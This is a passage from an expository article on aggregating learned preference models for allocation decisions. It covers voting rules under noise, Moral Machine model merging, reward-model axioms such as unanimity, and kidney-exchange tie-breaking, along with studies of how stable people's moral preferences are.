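Adding voters doesn't extend the guarantee to close contests, because the required gap doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. Noise can only push a top-ranked option down and a bottom-ranked one up, and averaging over more voters doesn't remove this bias. Suppose 50.5% of voters rank four options x, y, z, w and the other 49.5% rank them z, y, x, w. On the true rankings, x narrowly wins, with 2.01 points per voter to 2.00 for y. With $\phi = 0.5$, the expected points per voter on the predicted rankings are 1.758 for x and 1.762 for y, so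 y is almost certain to win in a large enough electorate.

### How majority rules can flip

The second theorem in the paper concerns rules that follow pairwise majorities. When the majority preferences contain no cycle, such a rule returns the majority's order. Four examples are Kemeny's rule, Copeland's rule, Schulze's method and ranked pairs. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the voters' rankings, and Copeland's ranks options by how many others they beat. Schulze's method and ranked pairs use the size of each victory to resolve cycles.

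Kahng and colleagues prove that for any $\phi$ between 0 and 1 and any number of options above two, there are electorates for which all these rules fail. In such an electorate, every majority has a wide margin (a fixed share of the voters) and the majorities form no cycle, but with enough voters the predicted rankings almost certainly produce a different majority order.

The construction uses two groups of voters. With three options and $\phi = 0.5$, 500 voters rank A, B, C and 400 rank B, C, A.

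| Comparison | Votes on the true rankings | Expected votes on the predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 500–400 | 429–471 |
| A against C | 500–400 | 514–386 |
| B against C | 900–0 | 600–300 |

A wins on the true rankings, but B wins on the predicted ones about 94% of the time, and more often in a larger electorate. A's supporters rank B just below A, so a third of their predicted rankings reverse the two. The other group ranks C between B and A, so fewer than a quarter of its predicted rankings reverse B and A. A therefore loses more votes to the errors than B does.

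On the true rankings, Borda gives B 1,300 points, A 1,000 and C 400, and adding the noise doesn't change this order. With $m$ options, Borda would put A first in this construction only if A's supporters made up more than $1-1/m$ of the voters. So Borda is stable in this example partly because it passes over A, which a majority prefers to each of the other options. For anyone who thinks A should win, Borda picks the wrong option even with perfect models, while a majority rule would pick A if the models were good.

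Robustness can't show which of the two is right, since a rule that always chose the alphabetically first option would be perfectly robust. The case for Borda has to be that its winners are broadly acceptable, like Shelter in the earlier delivery example.

The theorem also doesn't show how often such electorates occur. In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of noise to simulated elections with 100 voters and ten candidates, replacing each vote with one drawn from a Mallows distribution centred on the original. Copeland, which the theorem covers, produced the most robust winners overall, with Borda second and plurality last. In elections with completely random votes, the Copeland and Borda winners kept at least an even chance of winning until the noise reversed about a fifth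 of the pairs in each ballot, while plurality winners fell below an even chance at about a tenth. The researchers tracked only the winner, whereas the theorem is about the whole ranking, but an organisation making a single donation mostly cares about the winner.

Majority rules became more fragile when Boehmer and colleagues split the voters into two groups with opposite rankings. A Copeland winner can then lose if a few voters swap their top two candidates, which is close to what happens to A. So the theorem is a reason to worry about majority rules when stakeholders are divided, but it doesn't show that these rules do worse than Borda in general.

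Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, drop the requirement that the result match the one on noise-free rankings. They ask how much total benefit a rule can lose when each voter gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from every option but submits a noisy ranking. Each voter's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, with an option's score equal to $\lambda$ times its benefit, so a higher $\lambda$ means less noise. In a large electorate, for $\lambda \ge 1$, the best option's total benefit is at most

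$$\lambda\,\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

times that of the option chosen, and this holds for both Borda and Copeland, however many options there are. If voters get the order right 90% of the time when one option is ideal and the other worthless, $\lambda$ is about 2.2 and the bound is about 2.7. The chosen option then provides at least 36% of the greatest possible benefit. Plurality's worst case is much worse and can grow with the number of options. This result supports using the full rankings, but gives no reason to choose Borda over Copeland.

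### Errors that the models share

Kahng and colleagues' results all assume that the program's mistakes about one voter are independent of its mistakes about another. This is a strong assumption because the organisers usually build every model from the same list of features and the same type of formula. Suppose many stakeholders care how fast a recipient can hand out food, but the list leaves this out. All their models will then undervalue fast recipients, and Borda will add the mistakes together.

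The effect is easy to quantify. If each model's error in an option's score has variance $v$, and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average over $n$ models has an error with variance

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging 23 models cuts the variance to $v/23$ if their errors are independent, but only to about $v/3$ if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. With that correlation, adding more models can't bring the variance below $0.3v$.

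Condorcet proved that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost infallible as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this fails in practice because even voters who never talk to each other share evidence and ways of thinking, so they tend to be wrong together. The problem is probably worse for preference models, which have even more in common.

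Models can share errors because they use the same type of formula, as well as because they use the same features. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 people in the United States about who should get a kidney. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Four gave weight to years on the waiting list only in the range of five to ten years, which they had been told was the average life expectancy for patients on dialysis. A linear model gives each extra year the same weight, so it would tend to mispredict the choices of all four in the same cases.

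No one appears to have measured this correlation for small preference models like Pittsburgh's, but researchers have measured it for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests, and that more accurate models agreed more in their errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), averaging 15 models' numerical estimates should have cut their bias by a factor of 3.9 if the biases had been independent, but on one set of questions it didn't cut the bias at all. Language models are very different from a linear formula with eight features, so these figures don't transfer, but they show how wrong the independence assumption can be.

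### Letting the data choose the rule

An organisation could also test several rules on its own data. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, split the voters at random into two groups, apply each rule to both groups, and measure how much the two rankings differ. They repeat this many times and choose the rule whose rankings agree most.

Kemeny's rule was the most consistent and came closest to the true ranking on votes simulated with the Mallows model, which scatters votes around a single true ranking. On real reviews of more than 1,600 proposals for a radio telescope in Chile, with ten reviewers per proposal, Borda was close to the best and Kemeny was notably worse, although the program had only 15 minutes per split to search for the Kemeny ranking. In 21 of 25 American city elections, at least one rule gave identical rankings for both halves of the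 votes every time, but it wasn't the same rule in each election. Stakeholders with different priorities have no single true ranking, so Kemeny's success in the simulation is weak evidence for using it in virtual democracy. The telescope results are more encouraging for Borda.

Splitting the voters mainly shows how much a result depends on who happened to take part. It can't reveal a feature that all the models lack, because both halves would share the error and give matching results. To detect a missing feature, the organisers would have to ask the stakeholders themselves to rank the real options in a sample of decisions, then compare the winner with the one the models produced. Kahng and colleagues didn't make this comparison, because they tested Borda only on simulated rankings.

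## Self-driving car dilemmas: merging a million models into one

A computer can count the votes of 23 models on each donation in the few seconds available. But a car whose brakes have just failed doesn't have time to count the votes of 1.3 million, so Noothigattu and colleagues merged their models in advance.

The answers came from Moral Machine, a website built to study how people judge such emergencies. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses which of two groups it kills. In one dilemma, the car kills either pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, or its passengers, including an elderly couple and a girl. A session has 13 dilemmas. The dataset contains 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors, an average of about 14 each.

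The researchers described each outcome by 23 features. Twenty of them count the victims of each type, such as pregnant women, male athletes or dogs, and another gives the total. The other two record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. A program fitted a linear Thurstone–Mosteller model to each visitor's answers, and the researchers averaged the weight vectors:

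$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i .$$

In an emergency, the car would pick the outcome $x$ with the highest $\hat\beta \cdot x$.

### How well one model stands in for a million

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the merged model by checking how often its choice matched the winner of a Borda count over the individual models. They first used simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With ten features and five options, the match rate rose to 93.9% as they added voters, and with three options it reached 96.2%.

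The simulation's design favored averaging. It drew every voter's weights from a bell curve around one common weight vector, so voters who leaned one way roughly balanced those who leaned the other. In a large electorate of this kind, the majority prefers whichever of any two options the averaged weights score higher. An electorate split into two opposed camps of unequal size would have been a harder test.

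A full count over the 1.3 million models in the real data would have taken too long even in a laboratory, so the researchers picked people at random, drew one ranking from each person's model, and applied Borda to the sample. Across 3,000 test cases, the merged model chose the same winner as this sampled count 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so the merged model went against the majority of the individual models in about one dilemma in 55. This result is more impressive if many of the dilemmas were close, because any sensible way of merging gets the lopsided ones right.

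These tests show that the merged model represents the individual models well, but not that the individual models represent the people. Noothigattu and colleagues couldn't repeat their simulated test of that step with real people, because nobody knows which outcome all 1.3 million would choose together in a new dilemma. They could have held back one or two answers per person and checked whether the models predicted them, as the Pittsburgh researchers did, but they report no such check.

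The individual models may be unreliable, because each has 23 weights estimated from only 14 answers. A program can usually find weights that fit all 14 answers perfectly, and scaling those weights up always improves the fit. The size of a person's weights, and therefore that person's influence on the average, can then depend on details of the program, such as when it stops.

Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few, but expect averaging to cancel much of the noise. They also report that other researchers later predicted Moral Machine choices more accurately by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to fit each person's model.

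### Why the voting rule stops mattering

The merged model includes random errors, so it implies how often each possible ranking would come up. Noothigattu and colleagues treat these frequencies as shares of an imaginary electorate, so a ranking that would come up 20% of the time is held by 20% of the voters. They prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters for this electorate.

The proof uses a relation called swap dominance. Option $a$ swap-dominates option $b$ if every ranking with $a$ above $b$ is at least as common as the same ranking with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. The table shows an electorate of 60 imaginary voters. Their rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which keeps the numbers simple. This model extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, and the theorem also covers it.

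| Ranking with A above B | Voters | Same ranking with A and B exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | B, A, C | 15 |
| A, C, B | 10 | B, C, A | 5 |
| C, A, B | 6 | C, B, A | 4 |

The ranking with A above B is more common in every row, so A swap-dominates B. A also swap-dominates C. A wins under plurality with 30 first places, against 20 for B and 10 for C. It also wins under Borda with 81 points, against 64 for B and 35 for C, and it beats each rival by pairwise majority.

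Theorem 4.1 in the paper extends this to every voting rule that is anonymous (treats all voters alike), neutral (treats all options alike) and monotonic. Under a monotonic rule, moving a winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose or turns a losing option into a winner. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all qualify. Under any such rule, the option with the highest merged score wins or ties for first place.

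The first step of the proof is that a higher score brings swap dominance. Let $\mu_a \ge \mu_b$ be the scores of two options, and let $u \ge v$ be two possible totals once the random errors are in. The case where $a$ gets $u$ and $b$ gets $v$ is

$$e^{2(u-v)(\mu_a-\mu_b)}$$

times as likely as the reverse, and this number is never below 1. Adding up all the cases that lead to a given ranking shows that $a$ swap-dominates $b$.

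Suppose that a rule chose $b$ and rejected $a$. Some of the voters who rank $a$ above $b$ have no counterpart with the same ranking but $a$ and $b$ exchanged. Let each of these surplus voters exchange $a$ and $b$. This raises $b$ and lowers $a$ in their rankings, so by monotonicity $b$ still wins and $a$ still loses. But the electorate is now the original one with the names $a$ and $b$ exchanged, so by neutrality $a$ must win, which is a contradiction.

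The voting rule looks unimportant under the theorem only because averaging has already settled the disagreement. In the first delivery example, the five stakeholders' separate models elect School under plurality but Shelter under Borda. The rules can disagree because neither option swap-dominates the other. After averaging, School has the highest score, and every familiar rule picks it, including Borda. The two camps are gone, since the imaginary voters are now all versions of one moderate person whose choices sometimes vary. This case would have counted as a mismatch in the accuracy tests.

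The contested choice is therefore made in the averaging step, where it looks technical. An angular mean, which averages only the directions of the weight vectors, would treat minorities differently, and any plain average gives people a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a small set of models might summarise the population more accurately than one. With several models, their theorem would no longer apply, so someone would have to choose a voting rule after all.

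### When a pooled model overrules everyone

Pooling, like averaging, produces a single linear model, and it is the usual way to train chatbots from human feedback. There the fitted formula is called a reward model, and its scores guide the training. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) asked whether a linear reward model meets two conditions. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the model scores the preferred option higher. If the majority preferences form a ranking that some weight vector can produce, pairwise majority consistency requires the model to give exactly that ranking. The researchers proved that pooling can reverse a unanimous preference and showed that it can also fail the second condition.

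In a small example of this, two youth clubs are equally needy, but one is closer to the donor. Two stakeholders weight need at 0.9 and closeness at 0.1, and a third reverses these weights. Each stakeholder answers all six possible comparisons once.

| Option | Need, closeness | Score for each of the two | Score for the third | Averaged weights | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuge | 10, 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 6.70 | 0.46 |
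| Hostel | 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Near club | 1, 9 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 3.93 | −0.40 |
| Far club | 1, 8 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 3.57 | −0.35 |

All three people prefer the near club to the far one, yet the pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks the far club higher. Its weights are 0.051 for need and −0.050 for closeness, although nobody thinks closeness is a drawback. This happens because two of the three people chose Refuge and Hostel over the clubs. Hostel has only one more point of need than the clubs, so a weight on need large enough to put it clearly ahead would put Refuge nine times as far ahead, which is too far for a two-to-one vote. A negative weight on closeness puts both ahead by moderate amounts. Only the comparison between the clubs is strong evidence against that weight, and the clubs differ by just one point of closeness, so ranking them the wrong way round worsens the fit only slightly.

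Averaging the weight vectors keeps the near club ahead of the other club, as it always does when everyone agrees on the order. But it also ranks both clubs above Hostel, even though a two-to-one majority prefers Hostel. The system that Noothigattu and colleagues built can therefore overrule a majority, though not a unanimous preference.

The problem isn't peculiar to the Bradley–Terry model. Pooling looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise a total penalty,

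$$\sum_{a \neq b} n_{ab}\,\ell\big(\theta\cdot x_b-\theta\cdot x_a\big),$$

where $n_{ab}$ is the number of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $\ell(t)=\ln(1+e^{t})$ gives Bradley–Terry. Ge and colleagues' theorem covers every non-decreasing convex penalty, apart from those that a tie between all options already minimises.

Unanimity can still fail with more flexible formulas. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. Better-chosen comparisons can help. A pooled linear model satisfies unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, the two options in every pair are the same distance apart, and at least two people have different priorities. Organisers who write their own test questions could get fairly close to this, whereas a project that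 learns from past decisions has to rescale or reweight the pairs it has.

Even then, pairwise majority consistency can fail, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable. If 51% of people share one weight vector and 49% share another, it requires the policy to follow the 51% completely, and to switch completely if a few of them change sides. Many organisations would prefer a policy between the two, so violating majority consistency is easier to justify than violating unanimity.

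Some majority preferences cannot be represented by any single linear model, however its weights are found. In an example from Ge and colleagues, six options each score 1 or −1 on one of three features and 0 on the other two. A seventh option, the compromise, scores ¼ on all three. Each of three stakeholders cares mostly about a different feature, so each ranks a different option first and the compromise second. The compromise beats every other option by at least two votes to one, and it wins a Borda count with 15 points to the runner-up's 14. But a linear model gives the compromise at most three quarters of the model's largest absolute weight, and one of the other six options always scores exactly that weight. A merged or pooled linear model therefore never ranks the compromise first, even though a vote among three separate models could select it.

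### Fitting with fewer violations

Ge and colleagues adapted Copeland's rule so that it meets both conditions. The rule considers only the options that some weight vector could rank first without reversing any unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one that beats the most rivals by majority. It then fills the remaining places in order in the same way. It has to check for unanimous preferences explicitly because, as they also prove, no linear rule based only on majorities can guarantee that it respects them. The rule assumes that each person's ranking fits a linear model exactly, which real rankings often won't.

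Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, published an algorithm in October 2026 that drops this assumption. (They also found an incorrect weight vector in Ge and colleagues' proof, but say that correcting it leaves the theorem standing.) The algorithm first lists every pair on which a majority agrees, unanimous pairs included. If the majorities form cycles, it deletes enough of them to break the cycles, but never a unanimous pair. It then gives each option $c$ an adjustment $\varepsilon_c$ on top of its linear score and solves

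$$\min \sum_{c} |\varepsilon_c| + \lambda \sum_{(a,b)} u_{ab}$$

subject to, for every listed pair with $a$ preferred to $b$,

$$\theta\cdot(x_a-x_b)+\varepsilon_a-\varepsilon_b \ge \eta, \qquad u_{ab}\ge \eta-\theta\cdot(x_a-x_b), \qquad u_{ab}\ge 0 .$$

Every weight in $\theta$ must lie between −1 and 1. The adjusted scores put every listed pair in the right order by at least a small margin $\eta$. $u_{ab}$ measures how far the linear score alone falls short of that margin, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this shortfall gets. A new option has no adjustment, so in use only the linear score remains, and it does not guarantee the right order.

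The researchers tested the linear part on rankings from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They drew 100 or 500 groups at a time and represented each statement with up to 768 numbers computed from its text. The table gives the share of listed pairs that each method put in the wrong order.

| Groups | Features | All pairs: Bradley–Terry | All pairs: new algorithm | Unanimous pairs: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs: new algorithm |
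|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 500 | 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 25 | 31.3% | 28.0% | 14.9% | 13.7% |

The result in the first row is striking, but it makes the model look better than it is. Five hundred groups supply at most 3,000 pairs, so the model has about one weight for every four pairs, and Nasipuri and colleagues measured the errors on the same pairs they had used for fitting. They didn't test the model on groups it hadn't seen, although an allocation system constantly faces new options. They also stopped the Bradley–Terry fitting after 100 rounds, which may have been too early to reach the best fit.

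The gain is small in the last row, whose 25 features are the closest to Moral Machine's 23. In all four runs with 500 groups and fewer than 768 features, the Bradley–Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the new algorithm. This is probably because the new algorithm treats a five-to-nothing preference the same as a three-to-two one, whereas Bradley–Terry counts every vote.

Fewer violations don't always mean a fairer policy, either. In the club example, with a small enough margin, the algorithm would find weights with no violations and rank the options as Refuge, Hostel, near club, far club. This is the ranking of the two stakeholders who agree, and it would be the same without the third stakeholder's answers.

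### What crash dilemmas have to do with allocation

Few organisations will face a decision like the ones on Moral Machine. The deaths are certain, the website labels the victims by sex and profession, and a visitor who clicks carelessly loses nothing. A critic can reasonably say that such trolley dilemmas are a poor guide to ordinary allocation decisions, which involve uncertain outcomes and degrees of benefit, and whose results often affect the people who make the judgments.

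Noothigattu and colleagues concede much of this. They say that visitors may be poorly informed or may not think for long, question whether sex and profession should count, and note that the descriptions leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. They attribute these faults to a first demonstration rather than to the approach, and point to the Pittsburgh project, where the stakeholders knew the subject and answered carefully. They also intended the car to use the merged model only when it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do. Designers could add ethical principles over time and use the model only for cases the principles don't resolve.

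This is a fair defence of the procedure, but not of the weights. It gives no reason to let the answers of 1.3 million self-selected website visitors set a policy, even for cars. Merging is also harder to justify for decisions other than driving. A food charity can wait a few seconds for a count, so it can keep its stakeholders' models separate and avoid the losses from merging them.

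## Kidney exchange: breaking ties with the public's priorities

A kidney exchange, like a food charity, has time to count votes. But Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, pooled everyone's answers into one set of scores. They kept the risk of pooling low by using the scores only to choose between plans that would give kidneys to the same number of people.

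Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate one but isn't a match. In a kidney exchange, such pairs trade donors. If a patient with blood type A has a type B donor, and a patient with type B has a type A donor, each donor can give to the other's patient. Three or four pairs can also trade in a circle. Surgeons operate on everyone in a circle at the same time, so no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Some exchanges also run chains, which start with a donor who wants nothing in return.

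A program searches for the combination of circles and chains that produces the most transplants, and several combinations often tie. Suppose another type B patient with a type A donor joins the two pairs above. Only one of the two type B patients can trade, and a standard program chooses between them arbitrarily. Many real exchanges give some patients extra weight, but Freedman and colleagues describe these weights as opaque and say committees set them ad hoc.

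### Eight imaginary patients

The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should not. Eighty answers favoured considering age and ten opposed it. The split was 53 to 5 for health problems linked to behaviour, such as diet or drug use, and 44 to 9 for other health problems. Having dependents came next, at 18 to 5, but the researchers left out that attribute and all less popular ones.

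This method measures which features come to mind, and the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Researchers later interviewed 20 people for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* and asked directly about features the participants hadn't raised. Twelve gave reasons for taking dependents into account, so the 2020 scores may lack a feature many people care about.

Three attributes with two values each make eight patient profiles, which can be paired in 28 ways. Another 289 people each saw all 28 pairs and chose which patient should get a single kidney, which gave 8,092 comparisons.

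| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Comparisons won | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
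| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores come from a pooled Bradley–Terry model in which the probability of choosing patient $i$ over patient $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

This is the logistic form used earlier, with $p_i$ equal to $e$ raised to the linear score. For example, the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the first patient in the table over the second, because 1/(1 + 0.236) is about 0.81.

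Pooling is less risky here than in the youth club example. Each profile has its own score and every participant judged every pair, so the model ranks the profiles exactly as a Borda count would. It can't reverse a unanimous preference as long as each person's own answers are consistent.

The pooled scores don't show who disagreed with whom, although the researchers had enough answers to rank the profiles separately for each participant. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, addressed how to combine conflicting preferences. The problem may matter less in practice than it could, since Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, found people's weights fairly similar in three real datasets, one of them about kidney patients.

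Another weakness is that both surveys described a waiting list, where patients don't bring a donor. People might judge a heavy drinker differently if his sister were donating a kidney to get him into the exchange.

### What the tie-breaker changed

The adapted program runs twice. The first run ignores the profiles and finds the largest possible number of transplants, $Q$. The second run looks for the plan with the highest total score among those that still reach $Q$:

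$$\max \sum_c \Big(\sum_{v \in c} p_{v}\Big)x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \ni v} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v, \qquad \sum_c |c|\,x_c \ge Q .$$

Here $c$ is a possible circle or chain, $x_c$ is 1 if the plan uses $c$ and 0 if not, $p_v$ is the score of the patient in pair $v$, and $|c|$ is the number of pairs in $c$.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each program. Pairs joined and left the pool every day, and half of the proposed matches fell through. Both programs matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard program matched about 62% of the pairs in every profile, but the adapted one matched pairs in the top profile nearly twice as often as pairs in the bottom one. Ties are evidently common enough for a tie-breaker to greatly affect who gets matched.

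Those effects were almost entirely limited to pairs with hard-to-match blood types, where the patient is type O and can only take a type O kidney, or the donor is type AB and can only give to a type AB patient. Other pairs did about equally well under both programs. Being old and a heavy drinker would therefore reduce a type O patient's chance of getting a kidney far more than it would for most other patients, though none of the participants had asked for blood type to make that difference.

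Replacing the scores with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, hardly changed how often the program matched each profile. Only the order counts when a tie is between two patients, but the size of the scores can matter when two plans differ by several patients. With the original scores, a plan that treats the first and last patients in the table (1.003 in total) beats one that treats the second and third (0.339). With the evenly spaced weights, the second plan wins, by 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases were apparently too rare to affect the totals, or they offset each other.

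### Being preferred and being worth more

A Bradley–Terry score reflects how reliably people choose one patient over another, not the social value of treating the patient. If everyone would choose a 30-year-old over an otherwise identical 31-year-old, the ratio of their fitted scores would grow without limit, although hardly anyone thinks the difference is important. Freedman and colleagues note that their top profile's score is more than four times the second's, but that this doesn't mean saving the first patient is four times as important.

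The scores would lead to terrible decisions if they were used as the value of treating each patient. The top patient's score is higher than the other seven patients' combined score of 0.48, so a program that maximised the total score would choose to treat that one patient over all seven others. The researchers had never asked anyone to choose between different numbers of patients, so they considered the scores inappropriate for such decisions. Requiring $Q$ transplants prevents the program from making such choices.

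This deals with the worst of the problem, but the order of the profiles still comes from counting choices, which don't show how strongly anyone feels. The researchers' rule that more transplants always come first is also a value judgment. Most people would probably accept it, but the researchers didn't ask about it in their surveys.

Public preferences also may not be the right basis for setting priorities at all. Rogowski and John argued in 2024 that the usual ways of combining preferences about healthcare don't necessarily lead to fair or socially valuable outcomes. Using preferences only to break ties limits how many decisions they affect, but doesn't answer that objection. Freedman and colleagues present their scores as a demonstration and advise against using them in a real exchange. Before any real use, they would want to involve patients, donors and surgeons, and to give whoever sets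 the priorities expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

### The same patients on another day

The 289 participants judged each pair once, in a survey that took seven minutes on average. Later studies tested whether people would give the same answers again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two studies in which people judged 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with many more people and eight features per patient.

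| | Boerstler, study one | Boerstler, study two | Keswani |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed (recruited) | 19 (30) | 52 (82) | 404 (1,410) |
| Sessions | up to 10 | up to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Answers against a person's usual choice, easy pairs | 1% or less | 1% or less | from 6% |
| The same, hard pairs | 5–10% | 12–14% | up to 20% |

These percentages can make people look more consistent than they are. The measure compares each answer with the patient the person chose more often, so it can't exceed 50%. If someone goes against their usual choice 14% of the time, two of their answers to the same pair will differ about 24% of the time. The people in the table had also passed attention checks and kept coming back, so other people may be less consistent.

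Careless clicking doesn't explain the changes. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues asked people to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs people went back instead of confirming less than 2% of the time. Answers that differed from a person's usual choice also took longer. On one hard pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People were least consistent when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Random utility models predict this pattern, so it is no reason to abandon them.

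It would be more serious if people's priorities themselves changed. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, linear models from two sessions of the same person agreed on an average of 83% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 78%. The gap looks surprisingly small, but the comparison is uneven because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise.

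A simulated person who followed one fixed rule reached 89% agreement between sessions, so much of the disagreement comes from having just 60 answers per session. The researchers take the remaining six or seven percentage points as evidence that people changed how they decided, but someone with constant priorities who answers close cases inconsistently would also produce a gap.

The larger study, by Keswani and colleagues, has better evidence of real change. Models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, and wavering at a constant rate wouldn't cause this. However, the correlation was weak (−0.12), and the sessions spanned days rather than years.

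Some people changed much more than others. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median, both on how consistent their answers were and on how well their session models agreed. This put 147 people in the stable half on both measures and 153 in the unstable half on both. The other 104 were in the stable half on only one measure. The stable group increasingly relied on the feature they cared about most. The unstable group used many features throughout and kept changing how much each one counted. The error rate of individual neural networks was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict answers that a person gives inconsistently.

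Researchers can't easily tell which answers a preference model should follow. People who consider fewer features in later sessions may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired after dozens of dilemmas. Their choices look the same in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. Consistent answers don't prove that someone has a considered view either. Among those who completed all five sessions, the most consistent people tended to say that more features mattered than their choices reflected.

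Repeated questioning helps with random wavering. If a person makes their usual choice 86% of the time, independently each day, the majority of three answers matches that choice 95% of the time. It helps much less when the person is nearly indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single survey adequate where 80–90% consistency is enough, but not for deciding who gets a kidney. They also point out that the patients still care about the outcome when the person judging is indifferent. An exchange could let people answer "undecided" and draw lots in those cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes hesitation as pervasive in such studies, so many people would probably answer "undecided".

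The tie-breaking method is less vulnerable to this problem than most, because its results in the simulation depended on the order of the pooled scores, and random wavering shrinks the gaps between scores more readily than it changes their order. A lasting change of mind could still change the order.

### Reasoning that a weighted sum misses

The 20 interviews show how people reach their answers. Participants imagined themselves on a hospital committee, discussed which features should count, and then talked through three pairs of patients. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Two counted child dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. One participant (P17) paid more attention to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar.

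Participants often made hard choices based on a single feature, though not always the same one. Given the same two patients, P5 chose based on the years of life gained, while P13 thought the other considerations cancelled out and chose based on time on the waiting list. Four people instead gave each patient points, which is much closer to a linear model. Many participants said that weighing and adding up features best described what they did, but they could only say which features counted more, not by how much.

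Four of the 20 participants also changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining a choice. P13 first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but decided during a comparison that it should, as a sign of quality of life. This suggests that some people's first answers are not settled. A short discussion before the survey might bring out more considered views, although an interviewer's questions can also influence their answers.

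Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a richer model to capture such rules. It replaces each weighted feature $\beta_i x_i$ with a learned function $h_i(x_i)$, so the score becomes

$$s(x) = \sum_i h_i(x_i).$$

Each function can be a straight line, a step or a curve that levels off, as long as it never switches between rising and falling. The model can also let one feature change how the others count.

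This model correctly predicted 90% of held-back answers in both of Boerstler and colleagues' studies, using data from 15 people in the first and 40 in the second. Ordinary logistic regression, a linear model, got 90% and 89%. On simulated people programmed to use thresholds and similar shortcuts, the richer model was right 89% of the time and logistic regression 85%. The gap may be smaller for real people because they follow such rules less strictly, or because the rules seldom affected their answers to the survey's random pairs.

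The richer model is useful mainly because it can show how a person seems to decide. For one participant, also labelled P4 but from a different study, it showed that having any dependents counted far more than how many there were, and that years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. The linear model captured neither pattern, yet it was nearly as accurate (76% against 78%). P4 could look at the richer model and say whether it was right.

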